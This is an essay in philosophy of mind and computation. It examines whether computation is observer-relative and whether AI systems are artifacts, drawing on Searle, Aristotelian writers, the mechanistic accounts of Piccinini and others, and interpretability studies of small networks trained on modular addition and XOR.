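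Premise 3, that a thing is an artifact if it is what it is only relative to makers or users, depends on the Aristotelian view that a heart's function is not relative to us. Surgeons call a malformed heart a heart even if it has never pumped, apparently because pumping is what it is supposed to do. If being a heart depends on having that function, and Searle is right that the function is relative to us, then by premise 3 hearts are artifacts. Searle could avoid this by defining hearts by their anatomy or embryonic development. But the premise would still lose its point, because if nothing has ends of its own, as he believes, calling something an artifact does not distinguish it from a tree in that respect.

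Aristotelians conclude that deleting a chatbot doesn't thwart any end the chatbot has. On Searle's view, the same is true of cutting down a vine. He would have to explain the moral difference between a machine and an animal in some other way, probably by appeal to consciousness, which doesn't distinguish a machine from a vine.

Premise 2 of the three-premise argument therefore comes from a philosopher who rejects natural ends, and premise 3 from philosophers who rely on them. The premises are consistent, since someone could believe in natural ends and hold that computation is never one of them. But neither Searle nor Feser holds both views, and anyone who did would need to explain why hearts pump by nature but brains could never compute by nature. Feser's direct argument from form and ends avoids this problem.

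### Language models

In recent writing about language models, the people who rely on observer-relativity are mostly not the people who call the models artifacts. The clearest example of the first group is Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher who says his argument does not represent his employer's views. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner 2026) argues that no program could make a machine conscious. The physics of a chip is continuous, and in his view a computation exists only when an agent divides that activity into a finite set of meaningful states, much as an alphabet divides sounds into letters. He calls computation "mapmaker-dependent" and says the mapmaker must already be conscious, so computation can't be what produces consciousness.

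This is close to Searle's argument of 1990, although Lerchner adds the claim that the observer has to divide the physical states into groups. That claim is open to doubt, because the circuits in a digital chip keep pulling each voltage back to one of two levels. A physicist who had never heard of computers would still find two groups of states, but would not find that one stands for 0 and the other for 1. Lerchner's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what the states mean than as a claim about how many there are.

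Lerchner's paper attracted a lot of attention for a work of philosophy, with 28,304 downloads in six weeks according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). *Computation Enables Action* finds some of Lerchner's concepts clarifying but calls it absurd to suppose that machine consciousness is impossible, because there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner doesn't dispute this point about brains. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, and denies only that its program could make it conscious. He also draws no conclusion about artifacts in the Aristotelian sense. He could accept that a conscious machine was an artifact, since he is asking what it takes to have experiences, not what it takes to have a nature.

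The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* also relies on observer-relativity. It follows Searle in classing machine computation with money and marriage, and it does not draw on Aristotle either.

Writers closer to the Aristotelian tradition tend to start from the claim that AI is an artifact. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (Menuge, 2025), Angus Menuge argues against the view that human beings are machines. His view of the soul owes more to Augustine than to Aristotle, but he uses Aristotelian language when he calls a machine an "externally configured artifact", a collection of parts that can only be acted on, and not a substance with active powers. He draws on this distinction to explain why a program stuck in an infinite loop needs something outside it to end the loop, whereas a person who notices that she is going round in circles can stop.

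Menuge uses Searle's Chinese Room to argue that a language model doesn't understand the words it handles, but he doesn't argue that computation is observer-relative. He comes closest to arguing that machines are artifacts when he remarks that any part of a computer remains the same thing when removed. That reason has nothing to do with observers, and it resembles the one Stump finds in Aquinas for denying that an axe is a substance.

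Menuge also says that nothing in a model such as ChatGPT lasts through time as one thing, partly because its weights are always changing. But the weights normally change only during training. They stay fixed while the model answers questions, and only the numbers passing through the layers differ each time. Fixed weights don't make the model a substance, since an artifact such as a hammock can be stable too, but Menuge can't use changing weights to show that it isn't one.

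In the same article, Menuge borrows a point from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, that a Turing machine is defined by its instructions, so anyone who changes the instructions has a different machine. This is similar to premise 1. If the weights count as instructions, each small adjustment in training replaces one machine with another, and no single thing learns. If they count as data, the same machine exists throughout. He doesn't say which they are, and the answer seems to depend on how we choose to describe the system. That is a kind of relativity, but it concerns whether it is still the same machine, not whether anything is computing.

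Catholic writers often reach the same conclusion by thinking about imitation. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time* (2026) defends the view, which it also finds in a recent encyclical by Pope Leo, that AI is only a tool. Its main example is the signature of the baseball player Pete Rose. Even a molecule-for-molecule copy would not be his signature if he hadn't signed it. The essay argues that the same is true of persons and rational activity, so an AI that passed every test would still be a copy.

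This argument doesn't depend on observers. A forged signature is forged because of how it came to exist, even if everyone believes it is real. So the essay gives origin more importance than Feser does, who calls it a secondary issue. The argument also doesn't separate artifacts from natural things. The essay says that no one could duplicate soap, hairbrushes, hedgehogs or starlings just by arranging matter correctly. If that is right, a copy of either a hairbrush or a hedgehog isn't the real thing, and we can't use the principle to determine which of the two an AI resembles.

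The essay comes near observer-relativity in a passage about poetry. It imagines a dog that has learned to fetch cards for treats by recognising their colours and patterns. One day the cards it brings happen to carry the words of a line of verse, but the dog has not written anything. The essay says the same of a language model, whose output may become a poem when a reader takes it as one. The model no more wrote that poem than the universe drew the constellation Orion. This makes the poem depend on a reader, but it leaves open whether the computation that produced the words also depends on someone, as premise 2 requires.

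The comparison with Orion also raises a problem for calling the model an artifact. Nobody made the stars in order to draw a hunter, so Orion as a figure is closer to the clouds that "mean" rain than to a hammock. Companies train language models to produce sentences for people to read, and an Aristotelian would cite that purpose to explain why a chatbot, unlike a constellation, is an artifact.

Mariusz Tabaczek, of the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, concludes that designers are very unlikely to build an AI with properly human virtues. He bases this on Aquinas's account of the virtues and an analysis of what kind of thing an AI is. He thinks a more limited AI might still be virtuous in some sense, but he asks whether people should describe the virtues of artifacts in terms developed for human beings. A similar question arises for anything whose standards come from its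 users. A knife, for example, is good if it cuts well, and Aristotelians have always been willing to call that a virtue of the knife, even though the knife doesn't benefit from cutting well.

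## Can a machine compute without an interpreter?

Searle concluded that computation depends on an observer because he defined it as the manipulation of symbols and thought that nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one. Defenders of the mechanistic account define computation without symbols. They hold that a machine computes because of the kind of mechanism it is, so nobody has to interpret its states. Miłkowski published a version of this account in *Explaining the Computational Mind* (2013), and its fullest statement is Piccinini's *Physical Computation* (2015).

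### Sorting nonsense

Many philosophers assume that computing is the manipulation of representations, meaning states that stand for something. Piccinini, in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, replies that we can define almost any standard example of a computer without appealing to representations. For example, a computer can alphabetise strings of letters that mean nothing. To order QXB and QAF, it compares the first letters, which match, then the second letters, and puts QAF first because A comes before X. It would follow the same steps if the strings were words.

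Searle would say that the letters are already symbols because engineers decided which voltage pattern to count as an A, but the sorting doesn't depend on that decision. The machine's parts respond one way when two patterns match and another way when they differ, and they would do the same if the engineers had named the patterns after hats and shoes.

Piccinini defines a mechanism as a system of organised components that perform functions. A component's teleological function, or what it is for, is its causal contribution to the goals of organisms. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose teleological functions include manipulating vehicles according to a rule that is sensitive to differences between parts of the vehicles. A *Review of Physical Computation* quotes a shorter version, in which a functional mechanism computes when it manipulates a "medium-independent vehicle" according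 to a rule.

A vehicle is a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change inside it, and leave it. In the sorting example, the vehicles are rows of voltages. The rule is a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, and the machine doesn't have to understand or consult it.

A computation is "medium-independent" if its definition doesn't mention any particular material. The sorting rule is about which letters match and which come first, so water pressures or flashes of light could replace the voltages as long as they differed from one another in the right ways. Digestion, by contrast, depends on the material. A stomach has a teleological function and turns inputs into outputs, but its task is to break down food, so a system that handled patterns of light instead would not be digesting.

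By Piccinini's definition, rocks, hurricanes and planets don't compute because they have no teleological function. The wall behind Searle has one, since it holds up the ceiling, but holding up a ceiling is not manipulating vehicles. When a reader asked whether simple enzymes might count as computers, Piccinini replied that some people think bacteria compute and that this is an empirical question.

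Medium independence has attracted more criticism than any other part of the definition. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that the phrase has two readings and that the account fails on both. One of his complaints is that it counts too many things as computing. Another difficulty is that organs usually have functions tied to particular materials. The heart is for pumping blood, not for moving fluids in general, so it is unclear how anything could be for computing in general. *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2022) raises this problem and concludes that it disappears once we consider what gives computing systems their functions. That seems right, at least for machines, since someone who replaces a worn-out calculator wants the same answers and doesn't care whether the new one uses the same voltages.

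Piccinini also had to answer the objection that makes premise 2 appealing. A reader of his post wrote that computers are extensions of the human mind and that no program functions without a human minder. Piccinini answered that organisms have to exist, because without them nothing would have a teleological function, but that no outside mind has to interpret the computation. If one did, he added, a computational mind would need another mind to interpret it, and so on without end. This regress is a problem only for people who think both that computation needs an interpreter and that minds are computers. It wouldn't trouble Searle, who used it to argue that brains don't compute. Piccinini's answer to Searle therefore depends on his definition of computation, which has to handle the case of a simple circuit.

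### One gate, two functions

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high voltage (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
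| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

If we read high as 1 and low as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The gate computes AND.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we read low as 1 and high as 0, the same four rows look like this:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
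| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. The American engineer Ralph Slutz used essentially this example in about 1950. The gate meets Chalmers's requirement because it gives the right output for every possible input. The tables record all its inputs and outputs, but they give no reason to prefer one reading over the other.

Kripke's quus raises a different problem. To interpret an adding machine as a quadding machine, we have to suppose that some of its outputs are errors, or consider numbers it can't represent. The gate never fails, and we have listed all four of its possible input combinations.

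Some functions stay the same when we swap 0 and 1. A circuit that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT whether we read high as 1 or as 0. A function with *n* inputs has 2^n rows in its table. If the function stays the same under the swap, the output in each row fixes the output in the row where every digit is reversed, so we can choose outputs freely for only half the rows. Therefore 2^(2^(n−1)) of the 2^(2^n) possible functions stay the same. That is 4 out of 16 for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf use this result to answer the suggestion that only tiny circuits are indeterminate.

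But engineers don't choose functions at random. Take the circuit that adds one column of a binary sum, and suppose its three inputs are high, high and low, so that it writes low and carries high. With high as 1, this is 1 + 1 + 0, and the circuit writes 0 and carries 1, which is correct. With low as 1, it is 0 + 0 + 1, and the circuit writes 1 and carries 0, which is also correct. The other rows work too, so the circuit adds on either reading. (The rightmost column has nothing carried into it. If engineers hold that wire at low, anyone who reads low as 1 will get totals that are one too large.)

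### Only the voltages

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst accepts that nothing physical makes the gate an and-gate rather than an or-gate, but in *Individuation Without Representation* (2016) he argues that its computation is still settled. He compares it with its mirror image, a gate that gives a low voltage only when both inputs are low. Either gate could serve as an and-gate in some machine. But if we put both into the same machine and feed each one high and one low voltage, the first gives low and the other gives high. Dewhurst thinks this difference is all we need to tell the two computations apart. The gates get their logical functions later, when people decide which voltage means "true".

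Dewhurst traces observer-relativity to the requirement that computational states represent something, so dropping that requirement should remove it. He agrees with Searle that the 0s and 1s are not in the physics, but keeps computation objective by leaving them out of his account of it.

But if only voltages count, then changing them changes the computation. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf point out that an and-gate that runs on water pressure would compute a different function from an electrical one. Two electrical and-gates that worked at different voltages would also compute different functions. By this standard, a company that moved its chatbot to chips with a lower operating voltage would be running a different computation, even though medium independence was supposed to let the same computation run on different hardware.

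Dewhurst recognizes that his argument might imply that no two machines ever compute the same thing, since no two are physically identical. One way to avoid this is to let experts decide which differences matter, as heart specialists do when they treat two hearts as having the same parts. He remarks that there is "a degree of observer-relative arbitrariness to any scientific practice" and thinks computer science is no worse than other sciences. That is a fair defence against Searle, since nobody concludes that hearts exist only relative to cardiologists. But it is still a problem to say that AND and OR are not part of computation, because most people who call something a computer mean that it performs operations like AND and OR.

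Piccinini has a similar view of swapping the digits. According to *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024), he calls it "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that changes neither how the system works nor what it can do. Searle would agree that the labels are observer-dependent, but he would say that there is no computation without them. Piccinini thinks the computation is what remains when we take the labels away.

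### Touch sensors

The philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks the difference between AND and OR is real and depends on what the voltages represent. On the semantic view of computation, which he defends in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, laptops and nervous systems compute because they have certain semantic properties, while rocks, stomachs and hurricanes don't compute because they lack them. He excludes the same things as Piccinini, but for a different reason.

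Shagrir's argument in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* starts from a gate that gives a low voltage only when both inputs are low. The gate controls a robot arm with touch sensors on the left and right sides of its gripping surface. In one set-up, a touch sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves if something touches either side. In the other, a touch sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so it moves only if something touches both sides. Shagrir says we would explain the movement by OR in the first set-up and by AND in the second. Since the gate is the same in both, the difference must come from outside it. He thinks it comes from what the voltages represent, because high voltage stands for a touch in the first set-up and low voltage does in the second.

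The philosopher Frances Egan, whose book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) prompted this argument, holds that the structures that compute are real, but that what they represent is a "gloss" we add when we describe them. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she agrees that facts outside the gate matter but says they are ordinary causal facts about which voltages reach it. She thinks that once we have specified how the gate behaves at each voltage, meaning isn't needed to determine anything further.

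Egan seems to be right about the arm. An engineer who knew the wiring could predict every movement without deciding what any voltage stands for. But Shagrir points out that we can extend the indeterminacy to the whole system. Suppose an input of 1 means that nothing is touching that side, and an output of 1 means that the arm stays still. The arm moves only when something touches both sides, so it stays still if either side is free, and the system computes OR. We can swap the labels again however much more we include in the system.

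The same example suggests that the swap doesn't matter much. "The arm moves only if something touches both sides" and "the arm stays still if either side is free" describe the same fact, just as "half full" and "half empty" do. We may find one more natural because we are interested in touching and moving, but both give the same information. If premise 2 meant only that people choose between such descriptions, it would be true of many things that nobody calls observer-relative.

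Shagrir also wants meaning to play a part in order to explain how thoughts can matter to what people do. If a brain works by responding to the shapes of its internal states, what those states mean might seem to make no difference to behaviour. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) argues that content can still be causally relevant, even if the computation does not respond to it, because the same physical state can realise several formal structures. Egan would presumably answer, as she does about the arm, that the wiring is enough without content.

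### What the locust multiplies

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf accept that there is often no fact about which function a system computes, and they see nothing wrong with that. Their best example is a neuron in the locust's visual system that helps the insect escape from things about to hit it. When an object approaches, the neuron receives one signal related to how large the object looks and another related to how fast it is approaching. The signals come together in a part of the cell that the philosophers call the merge zone.

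Considered alone, the merge zone could be adding two numbers, or multiplying them by adding their logarithms, as a slide rule does. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues, who studied the neuron for more than twenty years, concluded that it multiplies. They found that its branches put signals into roughly logarithmic form before the merge zone, and that the part of the cell that starts outgoing pulses approximately reverses the logarithm afterwards. The surrounding parts of the neuron therefore use the multiplication. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf say that these parts "tap it off", and that in another visual task other parts might tap off the addition instead.

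In their view, the merge zone is still indeterminate after all these discoveries, and the surroundings only select one of the functions it makes available. They speculate that brains may save resources by using the same circuit for different purposes.

This example is awkward for Searle because cells do the selecting. If the locust's neuron multiplies at all, it has done so for millions of years without anyone labelling its voltages. Searle would answer that a cell reverses a logarithm only under a description that we supply, so the neuron merely behaves *as if* it were multiplying. But we can't choose the description as freely as his argument requires. Gabbiani's data ruled out the sum, so someone who said that the neuron adds would have to explain why its firing doesn't match.

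*The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026), which Cambridge University Press announced for July, is a short book on indeterminacy for a wider audience. Copeland and Shagrir agree that the physical facts about a gate often leave open which function it computes. Copeland accepts this indeterminacy, while Shagrir thinks meaning can remove it.

### Three voltages and a plankton

The mechanists are now divided over how to group physical states, not how to label them, and in one respect this problem is harder than the locust. Shagrir invented the standard example in 2001. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use a version in which a circuit distinguishes low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4) and high (5–6) voltages. It gives a low output when both inputs are low, a high output when both are high, and a medium output otherwise. To describe it in 0s and 1s, we have to group the medium voltage with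 either the high or the low. In the table, 0 always stands for the lower group and 1 for the higher, and the order of the inputs makes no difference.

| Inputs | Output | Medium grouped with high | Medium grouped with low |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
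| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The third column is OR and the fourth is AND. The circuit moves a robot arm, and the medium output swings it between 45 and 90 degrees. Whether we call the circuit an or-gate or an and-gate depends on whether we count that swing as a movement, and we can't settle that by watching the arm.

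Piccinini answers that a computing system usually performs its maximal task, the one that uses all the differences the system responds to. The circuit would then compute the function with three values. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf reply that engineers often build parts with more capacity than a given job requires. The arithmetic unit of a computer chip, for example, has more inputs than any one of its operations needs. They add that evolution doesn't always produce the best possible design.

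When a system's internal workings don't settle what it computes, they propose looking at what the system does for the organism in its environment. They imagine a plankton with two light detectors. If both are dark, it drifts. If both receive bright light, it swims up. In every other case it moves sideways. Suppose its ancestors survived because swimming up in bright light took them to food near the surface. Then only the case where both detectors receive bright light matters, so the plankton computes AND. If they survived because moving in any light took them away from crowded water, it computes OR. If both benefits explain their survival, it computes both.

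Unlike Shagrir, they don't say that the plankton's states represent food or crowds. They think computation needs only functions, and a heart has a function without representing anything. They answer Kripke's question about errors by appealing to evolution. If the plankton swims up in the dark, it has miscomputed, because evolution didn't select its visual system to do that, and no programmer has to say so. Buechner's objection still applies. The plankton's ancestors met only so many levels of light, and a rival function that differs only at levels they never met would have served them equally well.

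Their proposal has strange results. If half the plankton drifted to another continent, where the part of the animal that had used the AND output worked without that output, then on their view those plankton's visual systems would no longer compute, although nothing in them had changed physically. They also accept that two physically identical plankton could compute different functions if a part evolved in one and an exact copy of it arose by chance in the other. They conclude that there is no actual computation outside a functional context.

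A machine formed by chance on an uninhabited planet, exactly like one that runs a chatbot, has no such context. According to Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, it would not be computing anything, since neither evolution nor a designer gave it a function. Searle reaches the same conclusion because he denies that it has symbols. So a theorist can hold that computation needs no interpreter and still agree with Searle about this case, which seemed the hardest for him.

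### Whose goals?

The dispute over the plankton makes it matter where teleological functions come from. On the best-known theory, the selected effects account, a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf rely on a version of this theory. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini (2024) contrast it with Piccinini's goal-contribution account, on which a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals. On this account, a heart is for pumping because pumping now keeps the animal alive, whatever happened to its ancestors.

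*Functional Mechanisms*, a chapter from Piccinini's 2020 book, divides goals into two kinds. Biological goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping. Non-biological goals are any others organisms pursue, such as doing a tax return. Each function also has situations in which performing it is appropriate. A smoke alarm that has never gone off still has a function, because it would help in a fire.

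*The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, by Maley and Piccinini, defines the teleological functions of both organs and artifacts as stable contributions to the objective goals of organisms. (Maley rejects Piccinini's account of computation, though he helped develop this account of functions.) A kidney contributes to the goals of the animal it is part of, and a calculator to the goals of the people who use it. The calculator has no goals of its own, so if nobody had any use for its sums, or for anything else it does, it would have no teleological function and would not be a computing system in Piccinini's sense.

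This dependence on organisms differs from the dependence on interpreters in Searle's account, because Piccinini's theory treats the goals a machine serves as a fact about the world. A beaver's dam helps the beaver whether or not the beaver thinks about dams. A pacemaker whose chip times its pulses can help keep a dog alive although the dog knows nothing about it. People can also be wrong about what a machine is for. If a company sells a program as a tutor and its customers use it only to cheat, the program regularly contributes to cheating, whatever the company believes.

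So on the mechanistic account, computation may be objective and computers may still be artifacts. Piccinini would reject premise 2 as it stands, because a brain computes for the sake of its own organism and nobody assigns the computation. But he could accept a weaker premise about machines, that a thing that has no goals and is not part of anything with goals computes only by serving the goals of something else. This is close to the narrower premise that suits Feser, that things without a natural tendency to compute do so only relative to someone. Piccinini's version has the advantage that we can ask whether a machine has goals without first deciding whether it computes by nature.

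The chatbot that formed by chance would then have no teleological function before the astronaut arrived. If she kept asking it questions and found the answers useful, it would acquire one, and it would be computing in Piccinini's sense even if she took it for an oracle and had never heard of computers. Searle might say that it computes only once she treats its output as answers, so on both accounts it would start computing at nearly the same time, though for different reasons. Piccinini allows that things without functions can compute in "broader, weaker senses". He and Anderson develop a broader sense in a later book, and in that sense the machine was computing before she landed.

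### Ends by another name

Aristotelians can reply that Searle's critics set out to show that computation is a fact of nature that requires no interpreter, but the most careful of them found that they could not distinguish computers from rocks without saying what things are for. Their definition of a computer therefore depends on purposes, as Feser would expect, since he thinks the idea of a program already does. Piccinini's view of artifacts also resembles Feser's, since both hold that the goals of living things come first and that a hammock or a calculator gets its purpose from them.

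Mechanists deny that they have brought back anything Aristotelian. One reader told Piccinini that purpose is "in the eye of the beholder", and he conceded that some of it might be. But he defines teleological functions in terms of present causal powers, so facts that don't involve purpose make statements about purpose true. "The heart is for pumping blood" is true because pumping regularly helps to keep the animal alive, which is a causal claim that a physiologist can test by stopping the heart.

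The Aristotelian can ask why survival counts as a goal. Animals regularly survive for a time and then die, and their bodies contribute causally to both. To count the beating of the heart as a function, but not the slow hardening of the arteries, is already to assume that the animal's life is its end and its death a failure. Piccinini could answer that organisms actively keep themselves alive by looking for food, repairing wounds and fighting infections, and do nothing comparable to harden their arteries. "Goal" would then mean what this activity tends to produce. The Aristotelian would reply that such a tendency is exactly what an intrinsic end is, since even a vine has ends, though it has no mind.

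The two views differ over whether facts about such tendencies are basic or consist of simpler causal facts. The answer matters for biology, but it does not affect the case of the calculator, because on both views a calculator does sums for the sake of something alive.

Searle would disagree with both of them, since he holds that survival is a goal only because we value it. If he is right, defining computation in terms of teleological functions makes it observer-relative again, and a brain would compute only relative to people who care whether its owner lives. The mechanistic account therefore meets his objection only if animals have goals that don't depend on anyone's values. Whether they do is a question about living things, which further work on circuits won't settle.

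## Do a trained network's weights settle what it computes?

A critic of premise 2 might say that nobody assigned the weights of a trained network, so whatever it computes seems to be a fact about the weights and not about us. A defender has a strong answer, that "weight" is already a computational description. A memory chip contains electric charges, and a row of sixteen of them stands for 0.3 only because engineers adopted a code that gives it that value. "Training step" is also a computational description, since it means a change to the weights. If computation exists only relative to an observer, so do weights and training steps, and a critic can't use either to show that a network computes on its own.

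This blocks the critic's argument, but it doesn't support premise 2. It only shows what else would depend on people if the premise were true. To test the premise, we have to describe the machine without computational words and see what is left.

### Charges and copies

Much about a trained network would be true even if nobody had ever read a charge as a digit. Each memory cell holds a small charge or hardly any. When the machine reads the cell, the charge affects a voltage, the voltage switches transistors, and after many more steps a pattern lights up on a screen. If someone changes the charges in enough cells, a different pattern lights up. During training, the charges change in ways that depend on the text engineers feed in.

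In many memory chips, some cells hold a charge for a 1 and others hold a charge for a 0, and the circuit that reads them corrects for the difference. Searle could use this as an example, because the 1s in such a chip don't all hold a charge. But they have the same effect on the rest of the chip, so a physicist who had never heard of digits could still group them together.

Companies also copy one chatbot's weights onto thousands of chips. The copies differ in many physical details, but if an engineer alters some cells in the original before copying it, the corresponding cells in every copy are different too, and every copy answers the same question differently than it would have without the alteration. The physicist could discover this correspondence as well.

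Weights don't settle much by themselves. A music player could open a file of weights and play it as noise, and a network with a different layout would multiply the same numbers in a different order and give different answers. So the useful question is what the weights settle once a machine uses them in a particular way.

### Adding on a circle

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers from its weights and internal activity. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 68 + 57 is 12.

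The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was adding in a way that nobody had programmed. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles of the two numbers. It then scores every possible answer, and the answer whose angle matches the total scores highest. On one circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. But the network uses five circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, and only the right answer scores highly on all five.

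Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the network much worse, but removing everything except the five made it slightly better. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in one of its layers with values predicted by simple formulas in the sines and cosines of the angles, and the network's accuracy did not change.

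Their account of the training is also relevant to Ross's device that hands over answers in sealed envelopes. In the first 1,400 or so passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually came to rely on the circles, while its answers to those pairs stayed correct. Removing the circles had little effect on these answers early on and a large effect later. So the network gave the same answers first by recall and then by calculation, and its internal workings showed which method it was using. Ross would say that even the later network only simulates adding, but he can't deny that it differs physically from the envelopes.

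### Checking every sum

Kripke's quus differs from addition only on sums that nobody has done yet. Every sum this network accepts can be checked, because it accepts only 113 number symbols and a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in seconds. Any function that differs from addition modulo 113 on these symbols must differ on at least one of those pairs. If the network gets a few pairs wrong, the full set of results shows exactly which function it computes instead.

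The sceptic can still argue that a network that answers 12 to 68 + 57 may be a faulty machine for ordinary addition and should have answered 125. The weights can't rule this out, because what a machine is supposed to compute depends on somebody's purpose. A rival function that switches from one rule to another on a certain date would also require a breakdown. No part of the network responds to the date, so the switch would happen only if something changed the weights or the hardware.

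The sceptic's other option is relabelling, as when an engineer reads the same gate as AND or as OR. Suppose we relabel the network's symbols like this, multiplying by 4 each time and starting again at 0 after 226:

| Original label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 29 |

The new label for 4 is 29 because 4 × 64 is 256, and 256 − 227 is 29. If we continue to 112, we get 113 different labels. Where the network used to give 1 + 3 = 4, it now gives 4 × 64 = 29, which is correct modulo 227. Every other sum also becomes a correct product, as on a slide rule. Nothing in the weights makes the network an adder rather than a multiplier.

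But we can't relabel it as anything we like. In the table of sums modulo 113, every row contains each number exactly once, and this stays true under any relabelling that gives each symbol one label of its own. In the table for "pick the larger number", the row for 112 contains only 112, so no such relabelling turns the network into one that picks the larger number. The adding and multiplying descriptions both describe moving around a ring of 113 places, and the weights settle that the network does this. Searle would say that moving around an unlabelled ring isn't yet computing.

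Nobody could check a chatbot in this way, because there are far too many possible questions. But the weights and the machine settle its response to every question, apart from any randomness that the engineers add. Someone might still suspect it of computing a strange function that differs from the expected one only on questions nobody has asked, but only because we don't know what its responses to those questions would be.

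### Clocks and pizzas

Knowing which function a network computes is not enough to know how it computes it. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and argued that some of them used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found. They call the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle and uses the position of the midpoint.

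A clock face shows why this works. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the thin slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11, which also add up to 4 but have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every line. The networks compensate by using several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

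The two methods make different predictions about a network's insides. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with just one circle, it answered only 32.8% of the sums correctly and failed for particular differences between the two numbers, whereas a Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference in this way. When they isolated a circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The Clock network used attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each input contributes, while the Pizza network gave every input equal weight. Between these two designs, the researchers found a fairly sharp change from one method to the other.

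Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues, then examined the neurons in groups instead of one at a time. In both networks, the first layer's activity formed the same disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They also cite work by McCracken and others which finds that all these designs converge on one strategy, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem's way of identifying a number from its remainders.

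Part of this disagreement is about data, and anyone can check it because the networks are public. The rest is about how different two mechanisms must be to count as two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference in how the two networks' final scores behave, and that difference remains even if both networks make the same disc. Someone could reasonably describe the networks as two versions of one algorithm or as two algorithms, and the weights don't settle which description is right.

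### 45,702 explanations of one network

So far the dispute has been over two or three candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a network small enough that almost every candidate can be listed. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. People usually build XOR from simpler gates, which they can do in many ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the left input is 1 or only the right.

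The researchers used the two main strategies of interpretability research. In one, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then asked which logic gates the neurons in each part could be. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 readings each. In the other, they started from a known way of building XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tried only two ways of building it and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all. Together the two strategies gave 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers did not count readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1.

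When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but every network they studied still had more than one explanation under that strategy.

These numbers count both separate parts that compute the same function and different readings of a single part. If 85 parts of a network can each compute XOR alone, the network has a lot of redundancy, but that isn't indeterminacy, just as a building with several staircases still has a definite structure. The different readings of one part are a more serious problem. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. Like the circuit with three voltages, it is an or-gate if we group 1 with 2 and an and-gate if we group 1 with 0.

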